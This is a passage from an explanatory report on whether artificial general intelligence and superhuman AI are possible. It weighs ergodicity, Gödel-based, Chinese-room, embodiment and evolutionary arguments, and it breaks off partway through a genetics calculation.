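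Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and a win and a loss together multiply their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% per round. If everyone starts with £100, after 100 rounds average wealth is about £13,150 and the median player has about 50p, because a few people with unusually many wins hold nearly all the money.

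They connect this to machine learning. Training minimises a model's average error on its training examples. That average is a good guide to future error only if future examples come from the same probability distribution. In a non-ergodic world, they argue, new situations keep falling outside that distribution, so low error in training doesn't guarantee low error later. They conclude that nobody can ever collect an adequate sample of human intelligence or its environment, since both are non-ergodic.

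The gamble is a problem for this argument, because it is non-ergodic yet easy to model. A program can work out that the typical player loses, and can find a way to win. Someone who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round multiplies it by 1.125 after a win and by 0.9 after a loss, so one of each leaves them 1.25% richer. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and reply that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack recurrent patterns. But in that case the lack of patterns makes those systems hard to model, and showing that they are non-ergodic is not enough.

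Learning systems can also handle some non-ergodic data. Suppose somebody draws a coin from a bag of differently biased coins and tosses it forever. The process is non-ergodic because the long-run share of heads depends on which coin was drawn. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) analyses networks trained on many such sequences. The networks learn to infer the coin's bias from the early tosses, and with a large variety of coins their excess error falls steadily, as a power of the number of tosses seen. The paper treats this ability to adapt as a necessary result of training on non-ergodic sequences. However, all the coins come from the same bag, so the result doesn't show that a network could handle something entirely new.

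The lack of a guarantee is also weak evidence that machines will fail in new situations. Nobody can guarantee that a doctor who trained on past patients will treat the next one correctly, but most doctors do much better than chance. To show that machines must fail, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that new situations have too little in common with old ones for anything learned to carry over. If that were true, experience wouldn't help people in new situations either.

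### Their answers to the theorems

Defenders of AI sometimes cite the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and a group led by Kurt Hornik proved in 1989. Under the theorem, a neural network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs, to within any chosen margin of error across the whole range. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network can therefore approximate it.

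Landgrebe and Smith accept the theorem but point out three restrictions. It shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training on finite data will find it. It applies to a fixed function on a bounded range, whereas the ranges of natural systems are open and shifting. It also assumes that there is a stable function to approximate, which they doubt. They conclude that the capacity of neural networks is not the limiting factor, but that nobody has shown that a network could learn the right function.

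They are right about the first restriction, and the theorem alone is a poor argument for AGI. The other two restrictions are less damaging. A person's behavior depends on their past as well as their present situation, so no fixed function of the present situation alone could describe it. But a network can take a record of the past as part of its input. The networks that learn about coins apply a fixed rule to the record of past tosses, so their predictions change with each toss.

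Landgrebe and Smith also make three points against the argument from Deutsch's principle. First, they argue that the principle is a conjecture and that modern physics does not support it, because physicists' models are incomplete and work mostly for artificial or idealised settings. Both sides agree that it is a conjecture. But incomplete models are not evidence that nature does anything a computer could not simulate, a distinction Aaronson draws.

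Second, a simulation needs the equations that govern the brain and its exact starting state. That would mean specifying the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, together with the surroundings with which they exchange energy and information. Nobody has such a description or could make the measurements. This is a powerful objection to simulating a particular brain particle by particle. But Landgrebe and Smith make a large concession when they state that they do not claim the dynamics would be uncomputable if somebody knew them. They call AGI mathematically impossible, but this part of their case is an argument only against achieving it in practice.

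Third, even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system, and would not be a predictive model of an open environment. But the original brain isn't one either. If the simulation received the same kinds of input as the brain and responded as the brain would, it would manage as well as the brain's owner did.

### What people actually manage

The philosopher Jonathan Simon wrote the most detailed reply to their position before the latest paper appeared. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon 2024) answers the book on which that paper builds. Simon grants for the sake of argument that some complex systems can have no adequate computer model, meaning one accurate enough for the purpose at hand, and then reconstructs the case as two arguments.

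According to the coping argument, people cope with systems that nobody can adequately model. If our brains were computers, we could cope with such systems only by modelling them adequately, so our brains are not computers. Simon replies that "cope" is ambiguous. It could mean predicting and controlling a system to an astonishing degree, as adequate models would allow, but we plainly can't do that with the weather, the stock market or politics. It could also mean muddling through. People can't know whether it will be raining in their street at three o'clock a month from now, so they pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the market. A computer might cope in this second sense by using simple rules of thumb and statistics, without an adequate model.

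Simon's opponents deny that they ever argued in this way, but his point applies to the 2026 paper too. Landgrebe and Smith accept that people deal with non-ergodic processes. They write that the brain can respond adequately to such processes "without any preparation", and they call this intelligence. But a person who handles a new situation well has a lifetime of experience and a very long evolutionary history behind them. If a sample of the past is never an adequate basis for acting in the future, it is hard to see how people succeed. And if people succeed because the world is regular enough to learn from, machines can use that regularity too. Landgrebe and Smith could say that the brain has some further means of dealing with novelty. As materialists, they would have to accept that it is physical, and they have not identified it or shown that engineers could never build something that works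 the same way.

In Simon's reconstruction, the emulation argument is that nobody can adequately model the brain, so nobody can emulate it. He answers by distinguishing a particular brain from the general kind of system it is. Meteorologists can't predict exactly which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes typically do. Likewise, it may be impossible to build a copy of Simon that always makes the choices he would make, but human-level intelligence requires only a system with the relevant general abilities. Nobody can duplicate a particular artificial network's behaviour without the exact values of its adjustable numbers either, even though the network runs on a computer.

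Simon compares a simulated brain that misses some details to the SP-1200, a drum machine and sampler from the 1980s that could not reproduce the fine timing of human drummers. The results sounded mechanical, but they were still music. By analogy, a sceptic would have to show that whatever a simulated brain leaves out is what makes a brain intelligent. Simon's reply removes one argument that computation is not sufficient for intelligence, but he does not claim to have shown that it is sufficient. Some of the brain's abilities may still depend on details that a general simulation would miss.

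### Getting the results without the brain

A machine may not need to resemble a brain to do what a brain does. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Deep Blue, which found winning chess moves by a very different method from Kasparov's. Even if some feature of biological reasoning were extremely hard to reproduce, a machine might get the same results in another way. In that case, an argument that nobody can emulate the brain would not show that nobody can build AGI.

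William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, makes a similar case in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He argues that AI aims to find out how much of thinking a computer can do, and that copying the brain is only one possible route. He also objects to the standard of success in Landgrebe and Smith's book, which requires self-driving cars to have the reliability of a mathematical proof, though human drivers do not have it. And even if complex systems fit no known type of mathematical model, another type might be possible. Landgrebe and Smith give a partial answer in the 2026 paper, where they say they do not think the human mind can create the required mathematics, even with the help of computers. They may be right, but this is an unproven prediction about what mathematicians can do.

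Machine learning makes it less necessary to model an ability before building a machine that has it. The developers of a language model do not write equations for how people converse, because training finds the network's numbers. Parents also create intelligent systems without a theory of the brain. Chalmers notes that biological reproduction is at present the standard method of creating human-level intelligence.

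An earlier version of the objection, in Landgrebe and Smith's *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), was that human dialogue can't be modelled mathematically, so no program can implement such a model, and AGI is therefore impossible. Landgrebe and Smith did expect useful dialogue systems that fell far short of AGI. Chatbots now hold long conversations on almost any subject, although nobody produced the model of dialogue that was supposed to be necessary. This doesn't prove that chatbots converse as people do, and Landgrebe and Smith now describe language models as partial models that mostly get syntax right. But programs can handle much more of human conversation than the 2019 argument suggested.

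*Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) compares a machine's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which partially emulates the weather. The comparison weakens the paper's case, because forecasting programs are imperfect but still predict the weather far better than any unaided person can. A partial model can therefore outperform the people who would otherwise do the job.

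One can still object that trained systems have inadequate data. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail tests with truly new material because they "will not be able to cope" with sequences absent from their training. They dismiss high benchmark scores partly because test questions have leaked into training data. Leakage cannot explain an AI's proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, since no earlier proof existed. They could answer that mathematics, unlike a playground full of children, has fixed rules. They also argue that practical skills, which people use without conscious thought, leave no records for a machine to learn from. But a robot that learns by trial and reward can generate its own data, so the lack of records does not settle whether machines can acquire such skills.

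The objection is therefore best understood as a warning about what is achievable. It gives good reason to doubt that anyone will soon simulate a brain particle by particle, and some reason to expect trained systems to be least reliable where the world changes fastest. It does not show that machines must do worse than people in those conditions.

### Equal to a person, or better?

Even if the emulation argument succeeds completely, it shows only that a machine could think about as well as the person whose brain it emulates. A more accurate emulation would resemble that person more closely without being cleverer. Chalmers accepts that emulation alone does not clearly lead beyond the human level, and he relies on other methods, such as improved learning algorithms, to go further.

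The existence argument has the same limit. Known brains are evidence that matter can be arranged to think as well as people do, but not that it can be arranged to think much better. Someone could accept the whole case for brain emulation and still believe that human intelligence is close to the best any physical system can achieve.

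## Arguments from Gödel's theorem, understanding and consciousness

Some philosophers deny that a computer could match even one person, because they believe human minds have something no computer can have. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose have argued that this is the ability to see certain mathematical truths. John Searle thought it was understanding, and others have proposed consciousness, a living body or an immaterial intellect. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to digital consciousness, puts the Lucas-Penrose argument among those about what outputs a computer can produce. That argument therefore concerns what machines can achieve, whereas a computer without understanding or consciousness might still outperform everyone.

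### What Gödel proved and what Lucas inferred

A formal system consists of axioms, or starting assumptions, and rules for deriving further sentences from them. The rules are exact enough that a computer could check every step. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any formal system that includes simple arithmetic, a sentence about numbers that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". Logicians call it the system's Gödel sentence.

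Suppose the system proved its Gödel sentence. The proof would be a finite list of steps, and the system includes enough arithmetic to confirm that such a list exists. It would therefore also prove that the sentence is provable, which contradicts the sentence. So a consistent system cannot prove its Gödel sentence, and the sentence is true because it means that the system cannot prove it. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind also cannot prove its own consistency.

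Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem to argue that the mind is not a machine:

1. Any machine that produces truths of arithmetic by fixed rules corresponds to a formal system.
2. If the system is consistent, it cannot prove its Gödel sentence, so the machine cannot produce that sentence as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
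4. So for every machine there is something that a mind can do and the machine cannot.

An engineer could give the machine its Gödel sentence as a new axiom, but the improved machine corresponds to a new formal system with its own Gödel sentence. Programming the machine to keep adding such sentences forever doesn't help, because that program is also a finite set of rules, so the whole machine is still a formal system with a Gödel sentence it can't prove. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent has to name one definite machine and Lucas then has to find something it can't do.

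### Knowing that a system is consistent

The third step is the weak one. Gödel's reasoning shows only that the Gödel sentence is true if the system is consistent. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its Gödel sentence, which is then false. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that the machine can prove the same conditional statement. The person can establish more than the machine only by knowing that the system is consistent, and if the system is as complicated as a brain, there is no reason to think anyone could know this.

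The premise that someone could recognise the consistency of every consistent system is even stronger than it looks. Suppose a program lists everything a system proves and stops if it finds a contradiction. The system is consistent if the program never stops. Someone who could recognise the consistency of every consistent system could therefore tell whether a given program will ever stop, which no computer can do in general. Johannes Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, follows the philosopher Peter Koellner in objecting that the premise assumes what Lucas set out to prove, that minds surpass machines.

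The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes, because people withdraw one side of a contradiction when they notice it, whereas an inconsistent system would produce any statement. He added that we have to assume our own consistency if we are to think at all. His reply describes careful people fairly, but trying to remove contradictions does not show that none remain. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which seemed like common sense until logicians found a contradiction in it.

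*Provability of Consistency*, a logic paper from November 2026, disputes the claim that a machine cannot verify its own consistency. It argues that the sentence in Gödel's second theorem is stronger than consistency requires, and that ordinary arithmetic can verify its own consistency in a sense that goes back to the mathematician David Hilbert. If this is right, a machine can check its own reasoning in the sense that matters, but Lucas's argument fails even if the paper is wrong.

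### Penrose's refined version

Penrose defended the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He tried to show that if people's reasoning were a formal system, they could recognise its consistency. He argued that mathematicians accept a proof only when each step reduces to something obvious, so they could see that the system's axioms were true and its rules valid.

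Chalmers replies that a simulated brain would take in a statement, process it and eventually output "yes" or "no", without the explicit axioms and rules of a logic textbook. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules that prove exactly the statements it accepts, but the rules might be about as complicated as the brain. The steps a mathematician writes down can be obvious even if nobody could analyse the process in her head by which she accepts them.

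*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a new argument that most reviewers overlooked. This argument does not require anyone to inspect the system. A system is sound if everything it proves is true.

1. A mathematician supposes that a formal system F captures every method of proof open to her.
2. She trusts those methods, so on this supposition F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the supposition added as an axiom. If the supposition is true, F′ is sound too, because adding a truth to a sound system leaves it sound.
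4. So if the supposition is true, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true and F′ cannot prove it.
5. But she has just used her own methods to show that this sentence follows from the supposition. F′ contains both her methods and the supposition, so F′ can prove the sentence.
6. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture her methods. The same reasoning applies to every other formal system.

Chalmers considered this version much better than the earlier ones and traced its flaw to the mathematician's trust in her own soundness. Suppose a thinker is completely certain of being consistent and considers a sentence G that amounts to "I do not believe G". The thinker reasons that believing G would mean also believing that they believe it, which contradicts G. Certain of their consistency, they conclude that they do not believe G. But this is what G states, so they now believe G and have contradicted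 themselves. The same contradiction arises whether or not the thinker is a computer, so its appearance in Penrose's argument does not show that the mathematician isn't one. Chalmers concludes that people may be sound but cannot know it with complete certainty.

Penrose (1996) answered that people can safely trust their methods if they trust them only for statements that some specified computation never stops. One such statement is "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", which means that a search for an exception would go on forever. Chalmers's sentence is about belief, so it falls outside this class and the paradox disappears.

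However, the restriction also damages Penrose's own argument. Stern's line-by-line reconstruction relies on the principles that whatever people can prove is true and that once they have proved something, they can prove that it is provable. The logicians John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the early 1960s that these two principles contradict each other if they apply to all sentences. If they apply only to sentences of arithmetic, two of Penrose's steps no longer follow, because the supposition that F captures all human methods is not a sentence of arithmetic.

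Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, constructed a formal theory of truth and provability to test the argument, and found the argument invalid within it. The theory does prove a weaker conclusion that Gödel himself drew: either no machine can produce all the mathematics that an idealised human mind could, or there are mathematical truths that even such a mind could never prove. The theory can neither prove nor refute either half. Gödel believed the first but did not think he had established it.

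### Would it matter if the argument were sound?

In a companion paper, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner (2018) stresses that the debate concerns only the mathematics an idealised mind could produce in principle. Actual mathematicians get tired, make mistakes and die. The Gödel sentence for a network with a trillion adjustable numbers would have to include those numbers, and a person writing one per second would need more than 30,000 years to write them all.

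Even if a version of the argument were sound, machines could still do ordinary mathematics. Chalmers sees no difficulty in recognising that everyday mathematical methods are sound, and thinks Penrose's arguments apply only to unusual reasoning that repeats Gödel's procedure over and over. A machine could therefore prove every theorem that people have published, and many new ones, which AI systems began to prove in 2026. Gödel's theorem may also limit what any mind can prove, in which case that limit would give people no advantage over machines.

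Lucas argued that minds and machines are different, not that minds are better. He conceded that machines are "undoubtedly superior" to minds in some respects and that the question they fail on is rather trivial. Turing had already remarked that beating one machine with such a question would be a "petty triumph", since other machines could answer it. Lucas also allowed that people might one day build something so complicated that it answered Gödel's question correctly. He would have called it a mind rather than a machine, but it would still be an artificial intelligence as this report uses the term.

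### The Chinese room

Searle's 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* argues that running a program does not give a computer understanding. In its thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with huge rule books. People pass in Chinese characters, and he uses the books to work out which characters to pass back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of the conversation. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it manipulates symbols by their shape and has no access to their meaning. The essay *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism*, published by Against Professional Philosophy, defends the argument and connects it to Searle's view that understanding is a biological process, as digestion is.

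The systems reply, one of the main replies Searle discussed in the same paper, says that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rule books, and that the whole system understands Chinese, just as a brain understands although no single neuron does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and would still not understand a word of Chinese. But this may not show that nothing in him understands it, since his head might contain a second mind whose understanding he doesn't share.

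The robot reply is that symbols would acquire meaning if the computer controlled a robot with cameras and limbs, because its symbol for a hamburger would then have causal links to hamburgers. Searle objected that the cameras would only supply more symbols. Others suggested a program that simulates a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron. Searle answered that a man could run the same simulation by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes arranged like the neurons, and would still not understand Chinese. Some critics pointed out that we judge other people's understanding by their behaviour. Searle replied that how we know other people understand is a separate question from what we attribute to them when we say they do.

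Philosophers still disagree about whether Searle or his critics are right. But Searle's example cannot show that a lack of understanding makes a machine perform worse, because he stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. The comparison with digestion also works only if simulated thinking is like a simulated stomach, which digests no food, and not like a simulated calculator, which gives correct sums.

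The objection that machines lack understanding or consciousness implies a limit on what they can do only if some task requires one or the other. For example, a drug that cures a disease would still cure it even if the machine that designed it understood nothing.

### The dispute in *Nature*

In February 2026 *Nature* published a commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argue that AI already has human-level intelligence. They begin with a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. Their main argument about method, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is that nobody looks inside other people's heads to check that they understand, so we should judge machines by their behaviour too.

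Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence for AGI that Chen and his colleagues use. The lowest is adequate conversation. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges identified OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The next level is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. Chen and his colleagues think the best models meet the lower two levels, and they do not require AGI to meet the highest.

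The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, rejects their definition. He argues that it is circular if a "cognitive" task just means one that requires intelligence, and too broad because an imitation of intelligence could satisfy it, as fool's gold satisfies the definition "yellow metal". He adds that mathematics, language and science are results of intelligence rather than intelligence itself. He takes intelligence to be the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one to another.

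Listing the tasks easily removes the circularity. The comparison with gold is more interesting, but it doesn't show a limit on what machines can do, because Feser names no test that an imitation of intelligence would have to fail, the way fool's gold fails chemists' tests for gold.

The two sides also disagree about whether behaviour is evidence of intelligence. Chen and his colleagues treat intelligence as something we infer from accumulating evidence. Feser thinks no inference is needed, because we already know how computers work. Stage magicians use sleight of hand, so we know they aren't performing real magic, however convincing the trick. Likewise, he argues, computers respond only to the physical properties of symbols, so whatever they produce is a simulation of intelligence.

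*AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature* (Vannacci, 2026), argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of their behaviour, whereas we can explain the behaviour of language models by the fact that engineers designed them to predict text. But by this standard, people would no longer count as intelligent if neuroscientists ever fully explained how the brain produces behaviour. Also, someone can know a network's training objective without knowing what the network has learned in order to meet it.

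In a comment on the Daily Nous post, the philosopher Tim Maudlin offers a better argument against judging intelligence by behaviour. A large enough look-up table could hold a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. Objectors used to answer that such a table would be larger than the visible universe. Maudlin replies that language models prove an unintelligent system with generally good outputs can be much smaller. His argument may refute Chen and his colleagues, but it supports the claim that machines could far surpass people at intellectual tasks, because it means good performance doesn't require intelligence in Maudlin's sense.

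The comparison with stage magic fails at the same point. A magician only appears to saw an assistant in half, but a machine's valid proof is real, and anyone can check it. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, accepts this for programming, since a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. He doubts that it holds for consoling a lonely person or describing police violence, where people may want the words to come from someone's experience. This limits what a machine's words can be worth to people, but it does not stop a machine from doing science or engineering.

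### An immaterial intellect

Under Feser's post, one commenter asked whether there is any behaviour that computers will never produce because it requires intelligence. Feser names none in the post, and he allows that more data and better algorithms could make the simulation more convincing. But his account suggests how performance could depend on understanding. Words correspond only roughly to meanings, so a system that responds to words alone will make mistakes where the two don't match. Feser thinks this is why people can get AI programs to make errors.

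This rests on an argument that Feser has defended elsewhere, which comes from the philosopher James Ross and draws on an example of Saul Kripke's. Suppose a calculator gives the right sum for every pair of numbers that anyone ever enters. Its behaviour fits both addition and a rule that matches addition up to some enormous number and gives 5 after that. Ross argued that no physical fact about the calculator determines which rule it is following, since a faulty adder might work in exactly the same way as a machine that correctly follows the odd rule. But when people add, they are definitely adding. If they weren't, no one could ever reason validly, even when arguing that they weren't. So human thought has a definiteness that no physical process has, and no computer can think.

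Many philosophers would deny that human thought is so definite, or that physical facts leave the rule open. Even if Ross was right, the calculator in his example gives the correct answer to every sum. To derive a limit on performance from this argument, one would have to show that a system whose rules are indefinite in this way can't do some useful task.

The mismatch between words and meanings doesn't show this either. "Love" means zero in a tennis score, and the surrounding words usually make that clear. As another of Feser's commenters points out, people aren't telepathic. Children learn what words mean from sounds, sights and other people's behaviour, so physical evidence must be enough for them to learn to use words correctly.

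### Bodies and experience

Arguments from embodiment lead to more definite predictions about performance. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that most human skill is an immediate response to a meaningful situation, and that nobody could write it down as a set of rules. For example, a robot that moves a box has to assume that the walls have not changed colour and that countless other things have stayed the same. Programmers who had to state every such assumption would never finish. This was a powerful objection to the hand-written programs of Dreyfus's time, but it has less force against neural networks, which learn from examples instead of written rules.

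In the discussion under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), critics gave examples of what text leaves out. One had asked chatbots to draw a possum and label its body parts. The drawings were good, but a label such as "ear" might point to a foot. Another commenter, who works on computer vision, thought this was probably an engineering problem caused by training the language and vision parts separately. Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs the blog, reported that language models decide cases more like law students than judges. He thinks this is because they learn from written opinions, which omit reasons that often decide a case.

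Leiter's example is a good one because it concerns how well the models do the work. It suggests that a system that learns only from written opinions would misjudge what courts will do. But courts' decisions are public, so a model could learn to predict them from the facts of each case and pick up some of the unwritten influences.

Chen and his colleagues answer the embodiment objection by citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, objects that Hawking was still an embodied person who pursued his own goals. On the view Conner describes, general intelligence requires feedback from the world and the ability to adapt to it, but not limbs. This version of the objection is better, but engineers can give machines such feedback through robots, experiments and reinforcement learning. At most, the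 objection shows that a system trained only on text would be limited.

Consciousness might also matter for performance. The AI researcher Alexander Lerchner argues that forming new concepts needs an agent with experiences. The essay from Against Professional Philosophy argues that it helps to be aware of one's own ignorance. In August 2025 Google's Gemini model sometimes got stuck on a problem and produced repeated messages that read like despair. The essay argues that a person would have felt that they didn't know the answer and admitted it.

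There is some experimental evidence of a difference. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by the psychologist Gary Marcus with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, describes a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The models often agreed with the people. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently, even when the material explicitly warned of uncertainty.

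Overconfidence is a serious fault in a system that people rely on, and it could keep a machine well below the best human experts in fields where evidence is scarce. But the study doesn't show that the cause is a lack of consciousness. Weather-forecasting programs routinely give a 30% chance of rain, presumably without needing to feel unsure.

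## Whether evolution optimised humans for intelligence

One reason to think brains are close to the best possible is that natural selection has worked on nervous systems for more than 500 million years. If a much cleverer brain were possible, perhaps people would already have one.

The usual argument against this has four premises.

1. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, so intelligence spreads only where it helps with that.
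2. Selection works through small changes to existing bodies, so it can miss a better design that needs many changes at once.
3. A cleverer brain may need more energy, a harder birth and a longer childhood, and for our ancestors those costs could outweigh the benefits.
4. Technological civilisation began soon after some species became able to start one, which left little time for further improvement.

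If all four are true, only a remarkable coincidence would make people as intelligent as anything can be. Luke Muehlhauser's essay *Plenty of Room Above Us* therefore calls the human level a "narrow, accidental, temporary marker" and not a natural plateau.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, and it fits what people find difficult. MIRI gives the example of mental arithmetic, which is useful in science but which people do very badly. Our ancestors did not need to do long division. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) add in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* that there has been little selection specifically for reading or mathematics, so fairly minor changes to the brain might greatly improve both. Those changes might also worsen people's sense of smell or their skill at navigating by landmarks, but this would matter little to most office workers.

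The appendix may illustrate the second premise. Before surgery, an infected appendix could kill, so people would probably have been better off without one. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so each small step towards losing it may have done harm. A surgeon can remove the whole organ at once. Evolution could not have made some other improvements at all, since no animal could grow a silicon chip.

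### What a bigger brain costs

The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's body mass but uses about 20% of the body's energy, and in newborns it uses 60%. Hunter-gatherers were often short of food, so a brain that used more energy had to help them get enough extra food to supply it. People with easy access to food today could easily get those extra calories.

MIRI also regards the birth canal as a bottleneck, because a much wider one would hinder walking upright. Anthropologists dispute this traditional view. Holly Dunsworth and colleagues argued in 2012 that pregnancy ends when the fetus needs more energy than the mother's metabolism can supply, whatever the width of her pelvis. In 2015, Anna Warrener and colleagues measured how much energy people use when they walk and run, and found that those with wider hips used no more. Others defend a version of the old view in which a wider canal would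 give the pelvic organs too little support.

The dispute matters for human enhancement because caesarean sections remove a limit set by the pelvis but not one set by the mother's metabolism. It matters less for machines, which have neither limit.

Brains could also have grown for longer after birth. Children would then have depended on adults for longer, which Bostrom and colleagues think was vastly riskier for hunter-gatherers than it is now.

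These drawbacks help to explain why human brains are not bigger, but they don't show how much a bigger brain would have helped. Bostrom and colleagues put the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability in people at about 0.4. Squaring that gives the share of the variation in ability that is associated with size, about 16%, and larger studies since have found a weaker link. Most of the variation must come from other factors, and nobody knows whether selection for those faced similar drawbacks.

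### The least intelligent species that could do it

Bostrom concludes from the fourth premise that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", as he put it in *Science AMA series*, an online question-and-answer session. He thinks we filled that niche because we got there first, not because we are especially well adapted to it. If intelligence rises slowly and civilisation starts as soon as a species is clever enough, the first species to start one will be only just clever enough.

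Human brains grew slowly. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees roughly six or seven million years ago. A chimpanzee's brain has a volume of 275 to 500 cubic centimetres, and those of 46 American men ranged from 1,050 to 1,500, according to figures in Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). Most of the growth happened in the past two and a half million years, or about 100,000 generations, so the average gain was less than a hundredth of a cubic centimetre per generation. At that rate, a species that crossed a threshold would not be far past it by the time it began to benefit.

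The timing of civilisation fits less well. Skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco show that people had modern-sized brains about 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Perhaps early people lacked some ability that doesn't depend on brain size. There is weak genetic evidence for later changes. *Enrichment of genetic markers of recent human evolution in educational and cognitive traits* reports that variants linked to cognition are somewhat concentrated in parts of the genome that selection may have changed since our ancestors separated from the Neanderthals.

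However, people invented farming independently in the Near East, China, New Guinea and the Americas, and some of these populations had been separated for tens of thousands of years. They probably inherited the necessary ability from common ancestors, who did not farm. "Soon after" is therefore true only by the standards of evolution. A more stable climate, larger populations or accumulated knowledge may have mattered more than any late improvement in the brain. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a mutation which raises fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. At 29 years per generation, that is about 267,000 years, or most of the history of our species.

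Recency therefore gives some support to the idea that we are near the minimum intelligence for starting a civilisation, but it does not show how far we are from the maximum. The first flying animals were probably close to the worst possible fliers, yet nobody could have predicted a falcon's speed from that. Bostrom's inference does show that we would need a separate reason to think that the least intelligence needed for civilisation is also the most that biology allows.

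### Selection in the last ten thousand years

Geneticists can now test whether selection was still acting when civilisation began. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed the DNA of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East during the past 18,000 years. They calculated polygenic scores, which sum a person's genetic variants, each weighted by its association with a trait in people today. They then checked whether average scores had changed more than migration and chance could explain.

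The score for intelligence tests rose by 0.74 ± 0.12 standard deviations per ten thousand years. The scores for years of schooling and household income rose by 0.63 and 1.12. Most of the change took place more than 2,000 years ago. The change came from a very large number of tiny effects, since Akbari and colleagues had to discard between 449 and 1,056 regions of the genome before these trends stopped being significant. The trend for schooling also appeared when they used associations measured in East Asians, which makes it unlikely that ancient migrations in Europe had produced a false result. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* used a smaller sample of 3,244 ancient people and found that a score for general cognition also rose, while one for DNA linked to language stayed flat.

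A rise in the score predicts a smaller rise in intelligence, when both are measured in standard deviations. Suppose the score accounts for a tenth of the variation in test results today. Its correlation with the results is then √0.1, or about 0.32, so a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score predicts a rise of 0.74 × √0.1 ≈ 0.23 standard deviations in the results, or three to four IQ points. The actual change could be larger or smaller, because variants missing from the score may also have changed in frequency.

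It is also unclear whether selection acted on mental ability at all. Akbari and colleagues stress that test scores, income and schooling have meaning only in modern societies, and that the variants linked to them overlap heavily with those that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes. They found no trend in the score for brain volume. The result is also not evidence that racial groups differ innately in intelligence, though some writers use it that way. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026) explains that family studies, and tests of how well such scores work in other populations, count against that interpretation.

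If selection did favour mental ability, people ten thousand years ago were not at an optimum, and the population already contained the genetic variants for slightly higher intelligence. But the trend faded about 2,000 years ago, and in Iceland during the last century selection favoured variants associated with less schooling. This evidence fits the first premise well, but is weaker support for the idea that our species was steadily approaching an optimum and did not have enough time to reach it.

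### What the existing genes could add up to

The physicist Stephen Hsu argued in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) that living people already carry, between them, the genetic variants needed for a far more intelligent human. His argument depends on a short calculation, which is easiest to follow in a simplified case.

Suppose 10,000 genetic variants affect intelligence. Each has a favourable and an unfavourable version, which are equally common. All have the same small effect, people inherit them independently, and the effects simply add up. Everyone inherits one copy of each variant from each parent, and so has 20,000 chances of getting a favourable version.

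- The average person has 20,000 × ½ = 10,000 favourable copies.
- The standard deviation is √(20,000 × ½ × ½) = √5,000, or about 70.7 copies.
- A person with every favourable copy has 10,000 more than average, and 10,000 ÷ 70.7 ≈ 141 standard deviations. This equals √(2 × 10,000).

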